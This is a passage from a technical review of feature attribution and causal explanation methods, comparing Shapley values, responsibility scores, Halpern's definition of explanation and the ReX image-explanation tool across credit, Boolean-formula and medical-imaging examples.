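Input 1: [(1 − 1/2) + (1 − 1/2)] / 2 = 1/2

Input 2: [(1/2 − 1/2) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0

These scores agree with the causal answer, and they no longer depend on how the classes are numbered. But this replacement does not help with the alarm. When the only outputs are sound and silence, the proportion of silent cases is 1 minus the proportion with sound, so every score changes sign but keeps its size, and the switch still ranks first.

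A stricter value function solves this too. Let v(S) be 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant input always scores 0, because any sufficient set that contains it also contains a minimal sufficient set without it, so adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant input always scores above 0, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set and adding it never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The scores for the two-input classifier are 1 and 0. For the silent alarm, the switch scores 0 and each sensor scores 1/3.

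*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an overview of this work and bases its corrected scores on the logical definition of a sufficient set. The corrected scores summarise logic-based explanations, so their agreement with those explanations about which features are relevant is not independent evidence for either.

The correction also makes the scores harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023 that anyone who can compute a score that is 0 for exactly the irrelevant inputs can also tell which inputs are relevant. For a certain class of Boolean circuits, ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, but deciding relevance is NP-complete. So no method can compute such a score both quickly and exactly for those circuits unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva,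 Huang and Létoffé (2025) estimate their new scores instead, and report encouraging preliminary experiments.

### Responsibility as a rival score

The responsibility measure is another way to score inputs, and it is based on causes. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) illustrates it with a classifier that has four yes-or-no inputs. For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the output is 0. Changing x₁ alone turns the output to 1, so x₁ has a responsibility of 1. Changing x₂ alone, or x₃ and x₄ together, leaves the output at 0, but changing all three turns it to 1. If no smaller set of changes works for x₂, it needs two others, and its responsibility is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

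Bertossi uses "contingency" for the other inputs that have to change, here x₃ and x₄, as in the original Halpern-Pearl definition. Under the modified definition, x₂, x₃ and x₄ would form one joint cause, but the revised responsibility measure also gives 1/3. For independent yes-or-no inputs, an input's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal change set that contains it, or 0 if there is none.

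Reiter's theory of diagnosis starts from a system that behaves unexpectedly and searches for minimal sets of components whose failure would account for the behaviour. Bertossi connects this theory with responsibility by treating the classifier's actual output as the unexpected behaviour and its inputs as the components that may be abnormal. Each minimal diagnosis is then a minimal change set, so researchers can use diagnosis algorithms to find causes and responsibilities. They only need to be able to run the classifier, without knowing how it works inside.

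The different scores can be compared on the examples so far. In this table the Shapley values use averages over equally likely cases, instead of the baseline of no matches used earlier:

| | Average output | Same output or not | Guarantee or not | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input classifier: input 1, input 2 | 0, −1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Silent alarm: switch, each sensor | 0.17, −0.12 | −0.17, 0.12 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
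| Two matches, either enough: each match | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two matches, both necessary: each match | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the last two columns give 0 to every irrelevant input in the table. Of those two, only responsibility distinguishes the fire that needed both matches from the one that didn't. The guarantee-based scores always add up to 1, so two equally important matches must get 1/2 each in either fire. Responsibility scores have no fixed total, so a score of 1 means that changing that input alone could have changed the output.

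Responsibility also loses information, because an input's score depends only on the size of the smallest change set that contains it. An input in one change set of three inputs scores the same as an input in fifty such sets. Finding the smallest set is computationally intractable in general, even with yes-or-no inputs. When inputs can take more than two values, counting changed inputs treats a one-dollar rise in income the same as a $100,000 rise. Bertossi notes that the definition has to be extended for such inputs, as he and several colleagues did in 2020.

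## Income, credit and Boolean test data: do high attribution scores pick out causes?

Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input first, but the proofs of this use small artificial functions. To test whether high scores pick out causes in AI models trained on real records, researchers need a standard to compare the scores with. One such standard is the definition of explanation in Halpern's 2016 book, which combines causation with a guarantee.

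### Halpern's definition of explanation

The definition is relative to a set K of contexts, such as those that the person asking considers possible. As Chockler and Halpern restate it, a set of facts X = x explains an outcome relative to K if four conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: in every context in K, the outcome occurs when an intervention sets X to x.
- Causation: in every context in K where X = x and the outcome are both true, at least one of the facts in X = x is part of an actual cause of the outcome. The rest of that cause may lie outside X.
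- Minimality: no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.
- Possibility: X = x and the outcome are both true in at least one context in K.

The lender's formula approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds $225,000. An income of $150,000 does not guarantee a loan, so it explains nothing to someone who doesn't know the applicant's savings. But it does explain the approval to someone who knows that her savings are between $20,000 and $40,000, because her total is then at least $250,000 and would be at most $200,000 without her income.

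Chockler and Halpern prove that the causation condition is met automatically when the inputs are independent, every combination of them is possible, the output depends on nothing else, and some change to the inputs would alter it. Any minimal guarantee then contains part of an actual cause. Their example of how this fails for dependent variables has the same structure as the obedient gang, where the member's shot guarantees the death but is not part of an actual cause of it.

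Few facts about a realistic input guarantee the output, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, which he grades by two probabilities over the contexts in K:

α = P(some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause, given that X = x and the outcome are true)

β = P(the outcome occurs when an intervention sets X to x)

The first measures necessity and the second sufficiency. Both are 1 for a full explanation.

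### LIME and SHAP on income and credit data

Together with Divyat Mahajan and Amit Sharma, Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, turned these two probabilities into a test of LIME and SHAP. They trained AI models on three public datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income, from the 1994 US census | 8 | Income above $50,000 |
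| LendingClub, loans from 2007 to 2011 | 8 | Repayment of the loan |
| German-Credit | 20 | Good or bad credit risk |

For 200 random cases from each dataset, they ranked the features by their LIME and SHAP scores. They then searched for changed inputs that produced a different output, using Wachter's method and a newer one called DiCE, which looks for several changed inputs that differ from one another. They requested between one and eight changed inputs per search. A feature's necessity was the share of the requested inputs that the search found when it could change only that feature. Its sufficiency was the share found when every feature could change, minus the share found when that feature was held fixed. If a feature's value guaranteed the output, every search that held it fixed would fail, and its sufficiency would be close to 1.

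In German-Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed the output almost every time. Sufficiency was near 0 in both German-Credit and Adult-Income, because the search could nearly always reverse the output without changing the top feature. LendingClub was a partial exception. Its data include a loan grade that the company assigns to predict repayment, and LIME ranked this grade first in 98% of cases. Changing LIME's top feature almost always produced one changed input with a different output, but sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE.

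Mothilal and Tan conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient, but their figures are weaker evidence against attribution than this suggests. The German-Credit comparison is between one feature and a group of 17, and the group would probably score higher even if the ranking were perfect. The searches also counted only distinct changed inputs. A yes-or-no feature has just one other value, so when a search is set to find eight such inputs, the feature's necessity can't exceed 1/8, even if changing it always reverses the decision. Low sufficiency also doesn't show that a feature is not a cause. The refused loan applicant's income and savings were both but-for causes, although neither guaranteed the refusal.

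Features with higher scores generally had higher necessity, except for LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, which was usually education. The ranking failed more clearly on a hospital's AI model that uses 222 features to predict whether emergency patients will be admitted. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed that model's prediction almost twice as often as changing the first- or second-ranked feature. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked feature was the triage nurse's severity rating.

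SHAP may have done worse than it could have because the experiment used a single baseline made up of each feature's median. Mothilal and Tan show the baseline's effect with a model that outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. Both inputs are 1, so the sum is 0.55, and reducing x₂ to 0.49 changes the output. SHAP still gives x₂ a score of 0 with the median baseline, but 0.28 when the baseline is the whole training set.

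The experiment also ranked features by how often they changed in the counterfactuals. In 98% of German-Credit cases, DiCE's top two features were ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. But DiCE is designed to vary which features it changes, which inflates the counts for minor ones. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley scores and such counts are equivalent if the counterfactuals meet certain conditions. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which counterfactuals a method returns.

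### Three voters and a correction

Mothilal and Tan presented their definition as Halpern's, but Chockler and Halpern found three differences. Mothilal and Tan's version requires some part of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself, not only in combination with facts outside the explanation. It lets the test set other variables to values they did not actually have, and it always assumes K includes every possible input.

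Chockler and Halpern illustrate the first difference with three voters, A, B and C, who can each vote for a candidate or abstain. One vote is enough to elect the candidate. Under Halpern's definition, A's vote explains the victory because it guarantees the result and is always part of an actual cause, which is made up of all the votes cast. If A and C vote, for example, the cause is both votes together, because the candidate would have lost only if both had abstained. Under the experiment's definition, A's vote is not an explanation, because it is not a cause by itself when C also votes. The only explanation is that all three voted, which is odd because one vote is enough to win.

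If each voter is equally likely to vote or abstain, A's vote has a β of 1 under both definitions. Its α is 1 under Halpern's definition but only 1/4 if A's vote has to be decisive, because the chance that B and C both abstain is 1/4.

This criticism applies to the but-for test that the experiment used for scoring, but not to the definition Mothilal and Tan printed, because there the second difference cancels the first. If the test lets us suppose that B and C abstained, A's vote is a cause by itself in every case. Chockler and Halpern regard the second difference as an oversight that matters little when the test is but-for dependence.

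They write that the experiment's results carry over "essentially without change". This is right for sufficiency, since both definitions set the same condition. The necessity results are still evidence that changing a top-ranked feature alone often fails to change the output, but they do not show that such features play no part in causing it. With independent inputs, a but-for test may underestimate α, as it does for A's vote, but cannot overestimate it. An applicant with several sufficient grounds for approval would produce the same low figures.

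### Formulas with known causes

The income and credit data had no list of true causes. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, avoided this problem by training neural networks to compute random logical formulas. Each network had 12 yes-or-no inputs, and its formula used between 3 and 10 of them. Each network reproduced its formula with 100% accuracy, so the causes of the formula's value are also the causes of the network's output.

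They took each input's responsibility as its true importance. If every variable appears only once in the formula, two passes are enough to compute it. Take (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃ with all three inputs true:

1. The first pass works upwards and counts the fewest inputs that would have to change to reverse each part. The part x₁ ∨ x₂ needs two changes and x₃ needs one. Reversing either part makes the whole formula false, so the formula needs one.
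2. The second pass works downwards and counts how many other inputs would have to change along with each input. For x₃ the answer is none, so its responsibility is 1. Changing x₁ matters only if x₂ changes too, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

For other formulas, they searched the whole truth table, which becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

The study compared six standard attribution tools with B-ReX, which the researchers adapted from an image-explanation tool called ReX. The table gives each tool's average distance from the true scores for formulas with ten variables, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The second column of figures is for formulas that can also contain "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

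| Tool | "And" and "or" only | Also "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelShap | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.487 | 0.342 |

B-ReX came closest at every formula size, which is not very surprising because it is built to approximate responsibility and the other tools are not. In a separate test of whether the top-ranked inputs exactly matched the relevant ones, B-ReX scored 64% and Saliency 77% on one formula with two "exclusive or" parts.

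Some of the errors come from how the tools estimate the scores, rather than from what the scores are meant to measure. KernelShap and the sampling tool both estimate Shapley values, but on a formula made only of "and", KernelShap's top inputs were right 7% of the time and the sampling tool's were right 88% of the time. Most of that gap must come from poor estimation, and the standard tools ran at their default settings.

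The distance measure compares distributions that add up to 1, so it treats two inputs with a responsibility of 1 each the same as two with 1/2 each. The benchmark therefore can't give a tool a higher score for distinguishing the two match fires.

The tests used only ten formulas of each size, but the larger limitation is that logical formulas are very different from the functions that lenders and hospitals use. The formulas' inputs are independent and have two values, whereas real records contain amounts, ages and categories that depend on each other. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues accept that assuming independence in real records could give inaccurate results. A tool that does well on formulas may therefore still fail on credit data, although poor results on formulas are a reason to doubt it.

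### A refusal without a credit check

The formula benchmark also leaves out preemption, because the causal model behind its true scores treats the inputs as the only possible causes. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) test attribution on a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would also have been rejected, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice did not fail a check, and if we hold that fact fixed as the witness, a man with her credit would have got the loan. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the rejection, while her credit is not, because it has no such witness.

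The bank's rule, written as a function of gender and credit alone, approves only men with good credit. The two inputs play symmetrical roles in that function, so SHAP has to attribute the refusal equally to each. As in the Suzy and Billy example, the function leaves out what happened between the inputs and the outcome.

Urbaniak and colleagues then add chance to the example. The bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and loan officers sometimes depart from the result. The probability of approval is then 0 for a woman with bad credit, 0.18 for a woman with good credit, 0.045 for a man with bad credit and 0.9 for a man with good credit. If all four cases are equally likely, the average is 0.281. Learning Alice's gender first lowers the expected approval rate by 0.191, and learning it after her credit lowers it by 0.023. Gender's score towards the refusal is the mean of these two, 0.107. By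 the same method, credit scores 0.174 and ranks first.

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition supports the opposite ranking, with gender above credit. In 70% of cases the bank would have checked Alice only if she had been a man, and her gender is then a cause of the refusal. Her credit can be part of a cause only in the 20% of cases where the bank checked her. Causal SHAP, a version of SHAP that takes account of causal links between inputs, still scores credit higher (0.176) than gender (0.097) when the failed check is added as a third input.

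### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl's older probabilities of causation go wrong on Alice too. For a cause x with alternative x′, and an outcome y with alternative y′, they are

PN = P(y′ would have occurred under x′, given that x and y occurred)

PS = P(y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS is the probability of sufficiency. Here, PN is the chance that Alice would be approved after changing one fact and letting the credit check change as a result. It is 0.045 for her gender and 0.18 for her credit. Unlike Halpern's α, PN does not use a witness.

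Several explanation methods use similar probabilities. Galhotra and colleagues (2021) base theirs on contrasts between probable outcomes and, unlike Mothilal and Tan, account for causal links between features. Watson and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), look for minimal sets of factors, giving each set its own sufficiency score and all the sets together one necessity score. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) measures a feature's importance by the probability that it is both necessary and sufficient, estimated from inputs near the original.

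Urbaniak and colleagues' own score combines the two probabilities with witnesses. Halpern's definition requires only one witness that reveals dependence, while their score averages over many witnesses, so a computer can estimate it by sampling. The score is 0.263 for Alice's gender and 0.199 for her credit. Without witnesses, the figures are 0.210 and 0.240, which puts credit first again. In their tests, an exact search for causes ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the sampled version still identified causes correctly more than 85% of the time with about 60 variables. They also ran it on a property valuation model in commercial use, where its results differed from SHAP's, but the true causes there are unknown. The method needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened, which few lenders have.

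### Scores compared with interventions

Researchers can also look for causes by intervening inside an AI model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as it processed film reviews. They used a second network to break GPT-2's internal activity into 32,768 features and trained a small classifier to predict from those features whether a review was positive. They scored each feature by its contribution to the classifier's prediction. Then they altered features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

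SHAP and two gradient-based methods produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Their scores correlated only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28) and did not reliably predict the direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed features much better than chance (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the result was 0.52. Scoring what is present may therefore help little when the cause is something missing.

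These results don't settle how well attribution explains GPT-2, because the scores describe the small classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. Every score could be right about the classifier and still not match the intervention results. But the experiment does show that agreement between two attribution tools, often taken as reassurance, is poor evidence that either has found a cause. The tools may agree simply because they share a formula or a baseline.

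## An image label: which pixels were enough

The formulas used to test attribution tools had at most ten relevant inputs. An image classifier has tens of thousands, at least one for each pixel, and nobody knows the true causes of its labels in advance. ReX, the tool that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues adapted for their formulas, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the same label. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ladybug photograph, in which ReX finds a patch covering less than 1% of the image that the classifier still labels "ladybug" when a mask covers everything else.

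### A causal model of masks

The causal model behind ReX has two layers. In the first, each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original colour and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces it. The second layer is a single variable O, which is 1 if the partly masked image gets the same label as the original and 0 if it gets any other. A set of pixels is an explanation if two conditions hold:

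- When only these pixels are visible, O is 1.
- No smaller part of the set has this effect.

This is weaker than a minimal sufficient set, which guarantees the label whatever the other pixels are. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show the difference with the same ladybug. They took a patch that was enough for the correct label, "ladybug", and uncovered at most 20 more pixels. The classifier then changed its label to "adolescent newt", even though it labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

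An explanation in this sense also need not be an actual cause of the label. In the photograph, where every pixel is visible, an actual cause is a minimal set of pixels whose masking would remove the label. Chockler and colleagues prove that an explanation corresponds to an actual cause in a completely masked image, where the masking of its pixels causes the label to be missing.

An explanation of a label and the label's actual causes can share no pixels. Suppose an image consists of patches A, B and C, and the classifier gives the label only when A alone is visible, when just B and C are visible, or when all three are. A is an explanation because it is enough for the label by itself. But masking A in the full image leaves B and C, so the label stays, while masking either B or C removes it. B and C are therefore each actual causes of the label, and A is not part of any cause.

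Kelly and Chockler's remedy is a complete explanation, a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the label and that changes the label when masked. When they masked the ladybug's complete explanation, the classifier labelled the rest "leaf beetle". They also showed that a patch can be enough for a label but account for little of the classifier's confidence, a number from 0 to 1. For a photograph of a washbasin, the confidence was 0.6 on the whole photograph but only 0.04 on a small sufficient patch. The complete explanation alone gave 0.76, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". To get back to exactly 0.6, they had to show 82% of the photograph, because some of the remaining pixels lowered the confidence.

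### How ReX searches

Checking whether a set of pixels is an exact explanation is co-NP-complete, so no fast method is likely to exist. ReX approximates one in five steps:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles.
2. It masks every combination of rectangles and records which of the resulting images keep the label.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility based on the smallest combination that contains it and is enough for the label. A rectangle that is enough alone gets 1, and each of two that are enough only together gets 1/2.
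4. It divides the rectangles with high responsibility into four again and repeats the test, until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while it divides the other.
5. It repeats the whole process from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results for each pixel. Then it starts from a completely masked image and uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns.

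The repetition matters because a single division can cut through the important area. Chockler and colleagues show this with an image of a bus partly hidden by a person. After one round, the map of responsibility is crude. Later rounds reveal two peaks, one on each side of the person, and after 100 rounds the higher one is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for "bus", while the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one. The final set of pixels always produces the label, but it may include a few unnecessary ones because ReX's last step adds pixels without trying to remove any.

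Chockler and colleagues call the score in step 3 "sufficient responsibility". For a single pixel, it is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. This agrees with the standard measure for the missing label in a completely masked image, but it can give the opposite result for the label of the original image. If either of two patches is enough for the label, each has a sufficient responsibility of 1 and a standard responsibility of 1/2, like the two matches. If both are necessary, each has a sufficient responsibility of 1/2 and a standard responsibility of 1. A bright area on a ReX map therefore marks pixels that can produce the label with few others, and the label might well stay the same without them. The paper's pseudocode instead uses a formula based on the number of masked rectangles, which does not give the 1/2 in the paper's own example.

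### Comparison with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three classifiers (ResNet50, ViT and ConvNext) and four sets of images. ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD are standard sets. The researchers made the fourth by pasting black patches onto ImageNet photographs without changing the labels. The other tools only rank pixels, so the researchers applied the last step of ReX to those rankings too. The table gives the average results for ResNet50 on ImageNet.

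| Tool | Share of image needed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 5% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18% | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| LRP | 27% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GradientShap | 29% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 41% | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelShap | 67% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels appear in ranked order, and a higher score is better. The deletion score measures how much confidence remains as pixels disappear in the same order, and researchers usually prefer a lower one. Both scores are relative to the classifier's confidence on the full image, so they can exceed 1.

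ReX's explanations used the smallest share of the image in all twelve combinations of classifier and image set. This is partly because the test measures the size of sufficient sets, and ReX is the only one of these tools designed to find small ones. On insertion, ReX had the highest score in only seven of the twelve combinations. With ViT, LIME beat it on all four image sets, and ReX's explanations grew to 17% of the image on ImageNet.

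The researchers also checked where in the image each explanation's pixels fell. With ResNet50 and the pasted patches, 97% of ReX's pixels lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. On ECSSD, where people had outlined the main object, Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 67% of its pixels inside the outline compared with 62% for ReX. A low figure on this second test is not necessarily a fault, because the classifier may have used the background.

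ReX took about 6 seconds per image. Grad-CAM took about 4, including the time to extract a sufficient set, but it needs access to the classifier's internals, while ReX only needs to run the classifier. The computation needed rises when an image contains many objects. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) adapted ReX to object detectors, which locate and label everything in a scene. Explaining all the objects at once reduced the number of queries for ten objects from 2,071 to 271 with the detector YOLO. Part of the reduction comes from stopping at the first combination that works, so the explanations can be odd. For example, one "person" label was explained by a foot, although the whole body was visible.

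### Several explanations of one image

ReX's deletion score is much worse than GradientShap's. Chockler and colleagues argue that this reflects the images more than the tool. In a photograph of a starfish, for example, ReX found four separate patches that were each enough for the label "starfish". Deleting the best patch leaves three others, so the classifier's confidence stays high until most of them are gone. A photograph of a bison with only one such patch had a better (lower) deletion score, 0.10 against the starfish's 0.32. The argument is a good reason to distrust deletion as a test of explanations, although two photographs can't show how much of the gap between ReX and GradientShap it explains.

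It seems normal for a label to have several explanations. Chockler and Halpern imagine a photograph of a cat in which the ears and nose are enough for the label, and so are the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. A heat map, which colours pixels by their scores, would brighten all these areas. A viewer could not tell whether the label required both the ears and the paws or whether either was enough, which is the same difference as between the two match fires.

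*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, a tool that extracts separate explanations from a ReX map. For a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket", MultEX found three explanations. Two include part of the racket. The third is part of the player's shorts, which ResNet50 labelled "racket" with slightly higher confidence (0.25) than either of the other two (0.23). Someone who saw only one of the first two would conclude that the classifier recognises rackets, and would miss that it may also apply the label to a player without one.

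The number of explanations depends on what counts as enough. An earlier tool, SAG, divides the image into a fixed grid and accepts any combination of squares that keeps the label's probability above a chosen threshold, even if another label is more probable. This can produce thousands of explanations for one image. MultEX requires the original label to remain the most probable, but in Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's tests it still found more explanations than SAG because it doesn't use a fixed grid. They prove that the number of possible explanations can grow exponentially with the size of the image, so no tool can be guaranteed to list them all.

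Different classifiers also rely on different pixels. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 classifiers from five families, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average explanation ranged from 5% of the image for the largest ConvNext and EVA models to 25% for an older Inception model. Explanations from the best classifiers of each family overlapped little, scoring 0.14 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of pixels. Explanations were larger when the label was wrong, but only by about 2.6 percentage points, which is too little to identify a mistake in a single image.

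Kelly, Chanchal and Blake suggest that the small sets may be a sign of overfitting, where a model learns details of its training images that do not generalise. A less worrying possibility they mention is that these classifiers handle masked images better. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the classifiers use different evidence, because the study compared only the highest-ranked explanation from each. If the ears alone or the paws alone are enough for both classifiers, ReX may still rank the ears first for one and the paws first for the other.

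### Do pixels affect each other?

All these methods rely on the independence assumption, and Chockler's own papers differ on whether it is true. In 2024, Chockler and Halpern wrote that the assumption "in general, is not true in practice", because if some pixels show a cat's ear, pixels below them should show its eye. They adopted it anyway because it makes explanations much easier to find. In the 2026 paper on ReX, Chockler and colleagues call it an accurate description of images. Covering the ear with a black patch does not change the pixels that show the eye, and the result is still a valid image.

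The later paper has the better argument, at least for explaining a classifier. The ear and eye pixels are correlated because a cat produced both, but neither affects the other. Even in a model of the target system, the arrows would run from the cat to each group of pixels. The correlation matters instead for judging how likely various combinations of pixels are, and therefore which masked images are realistic.

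Pixels could conceivably affect one another. Chockler and Halpern describe two pixels that both have power, but the first switches the second off whenever the first is on. The classifier labels the image "active" if either is on. The equations are the same as in the story of Suzy and Billy, so the first pixel is an actual cause of the label even though it fails the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern suggest such links for future research, but their example is artificial, and they do not name an ordinary photograph with this structure. The 2026 paper claims independence only for pixels, and accepts that it may fail for AI models that first convert an image into concepts, such as "has wings", and then predict from those.

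### What should replace a masked pixel?

A more serious objection is that masked images look nothing like the photographs classifiers are trained on. A classifier's response to a few visible pixels on a blank background may therefore reveal little about how it handled the original. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every image ReX tests is unlike the training photographs, but they are somewhat reassured that the explanations usually overlap with the object.

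In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) ran ReX on a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, with several masking values. Each value produced a different set of pixels that the classifier labelled "ibex", and none of the sets included any part of the animal. The same happened with a platypus. They also found that no single masking value worked best for every classifier and image set.

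In causal terms, a masking value is the alternative to a pixel's actual colour. ReX compares the effect of the actual colour with that of, say, black, and the result can change if the alternative is white. Shapley scores depend on their baseline in the same way. Kelly and Chockler's 2025 definitions make this choice explicit by allowing any function to supply the replacement, including one that takes pixels from another photograph. The definitions clarify what an explanation means, but do not determine which alternative a user should choose.

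Chanchal and colleagues try to avoid the choice. Their method leaves the image as it is and switches off the parts of the classifier that process the masked area. It works on convolutional networks, in which each unit in a layer responds to a small window of the layer before:

1. For each unit, the method calculates what fraction of its window is unmasked.
2. If the fraction is no higher than a threshold, it sets the unit's output to zero.
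3. It passes the updated mask on to the next layer and repeats the calculation.

If nothing is masked, the network behaves as before. For the ibex and the platypus, the new method found sets of pixels that did include part of the animal.

The researchers then pasted each explanation onto 100 plain backgrounds and 100 photographs of other things, and counted how often the classifier gave the original label. That frequency is the β in Halpern's definition of partial explanation, measured over a chosen set of images. Across three classifiers and three image sets, the new method's explanations were on average 30% to 40% more robust than those of other methods. They also transferred better from one classifier to another. But even explanations that had kept at least 90% of the original confidence produced the label only about 20% of the time on photographs, so pixels that are enough on a blank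 background are often not enough there.

The method needs access to the inside of the classifier, does not yet work for transformers such as ViT, and lets some information leak across the edge of a mask where a window covers both sides. It also may not fully answer the objection. Forcing many units to zero may put the network in a state it never reached in training, which would replace an unfamiliar image with an unfamiliar state inside the network. People also find an explanation that includes the animal more plausible, but if the classifier had learned to recognise an ibex by the rocks around it, the less plausible explanation would be correct.

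### Explaining "no tumour"

Masking works poorly when the label means that something is absent. If a completely masked brain scan also gets the label "no tumour", the smallest sufficient set of pixels is empty, so the explanation contains no pixels. Heat maps have a similar problem. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) reports that when the AI model found no nodule in a scan, the map was brightest around the border of the image. The paper concludes that the model was not concentrating on anything inside the image, which gives a doctor no reason to believe the result.

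Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition of explanation already covers such cases, if one chooses the set of contexts K carefully. The choice matters because tumours are rare. Suppose K contains scans of the general population, and one in 1,000 shows a tumour. Fixing a single dark pixel at its actual value hardly changes that rate, so the label "no tumour" still occurs in about 99.9% of contexts, and β is 0.999. The necessity score α is also high, because in most healthy scans, brightening that pixel and others around it could produce a tumour. One dark pixel would therefore count as an excellent explanation of the absence of a tumour anywhere in the brain.

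Chockler and Halpern suggest limiting K to scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring both scores to be very close to 1. If half of those patients have a tumour, the single pixel's β drops to about 0.5. To get close to 1, an explanation has to include pixels from all the likely sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each. On scans where tumours appear bright, a grid of dark patches would be enough, as long as the gaps between them are smaller than the smallest tumour. One could restrict K further by blanking out every region that is not suspicious. The explanation would then resemble that of a radiologist who points to the most worrying areas and says why they are harmless. Chockler and Halpern did not build a tool to compute such explanations. They note that the grid would not explain why a photograph contains no cat, since cats come in many colours.

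The masking value also affects the explanation when a scan does show damage. *3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) extended ReX to three-dimensional scans and applied it to a classifier that distinguishes stroke patients from healthy people. The dataset had scans from 1,236 people, and the classifier was right for 97% of the 124 kept for testing. Masking with zeros produced an explanation close to the damaged tissue. Masking with pieces of a healthy scan produced an explanation in a different part of the brain, and masking with the average brightness produced no explanation.

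Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the second result might reveal a wider set of brain regions relevant to stroke. But the stroke scans and the healthy scans came from different collections, so the classifier may also have learned to recognise differences between the collections. Replacing part of a patient's scan with healthy tissue from the other collection would change both the effects of the stroke and these differences. The paper shows detailed results for only one patient and has no large-scale evaluation, which is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

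For scans with a negative result, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use a counterfactual instead. Beckers is one of the co-authors. Their method looks for a small edit that would make the classifier report disease:

1. Among the scans that the classifier labels as diseased, it finds the one most similar to the patient's scan.
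2. It takes the pixel values from that scan's ReX explanation.
3. It places a small rectangle on the patient's scan and moves the pixels inside it towards those values, one step at a time, until the label changes.
4. If the label does not change, it tries a larger rectangle.

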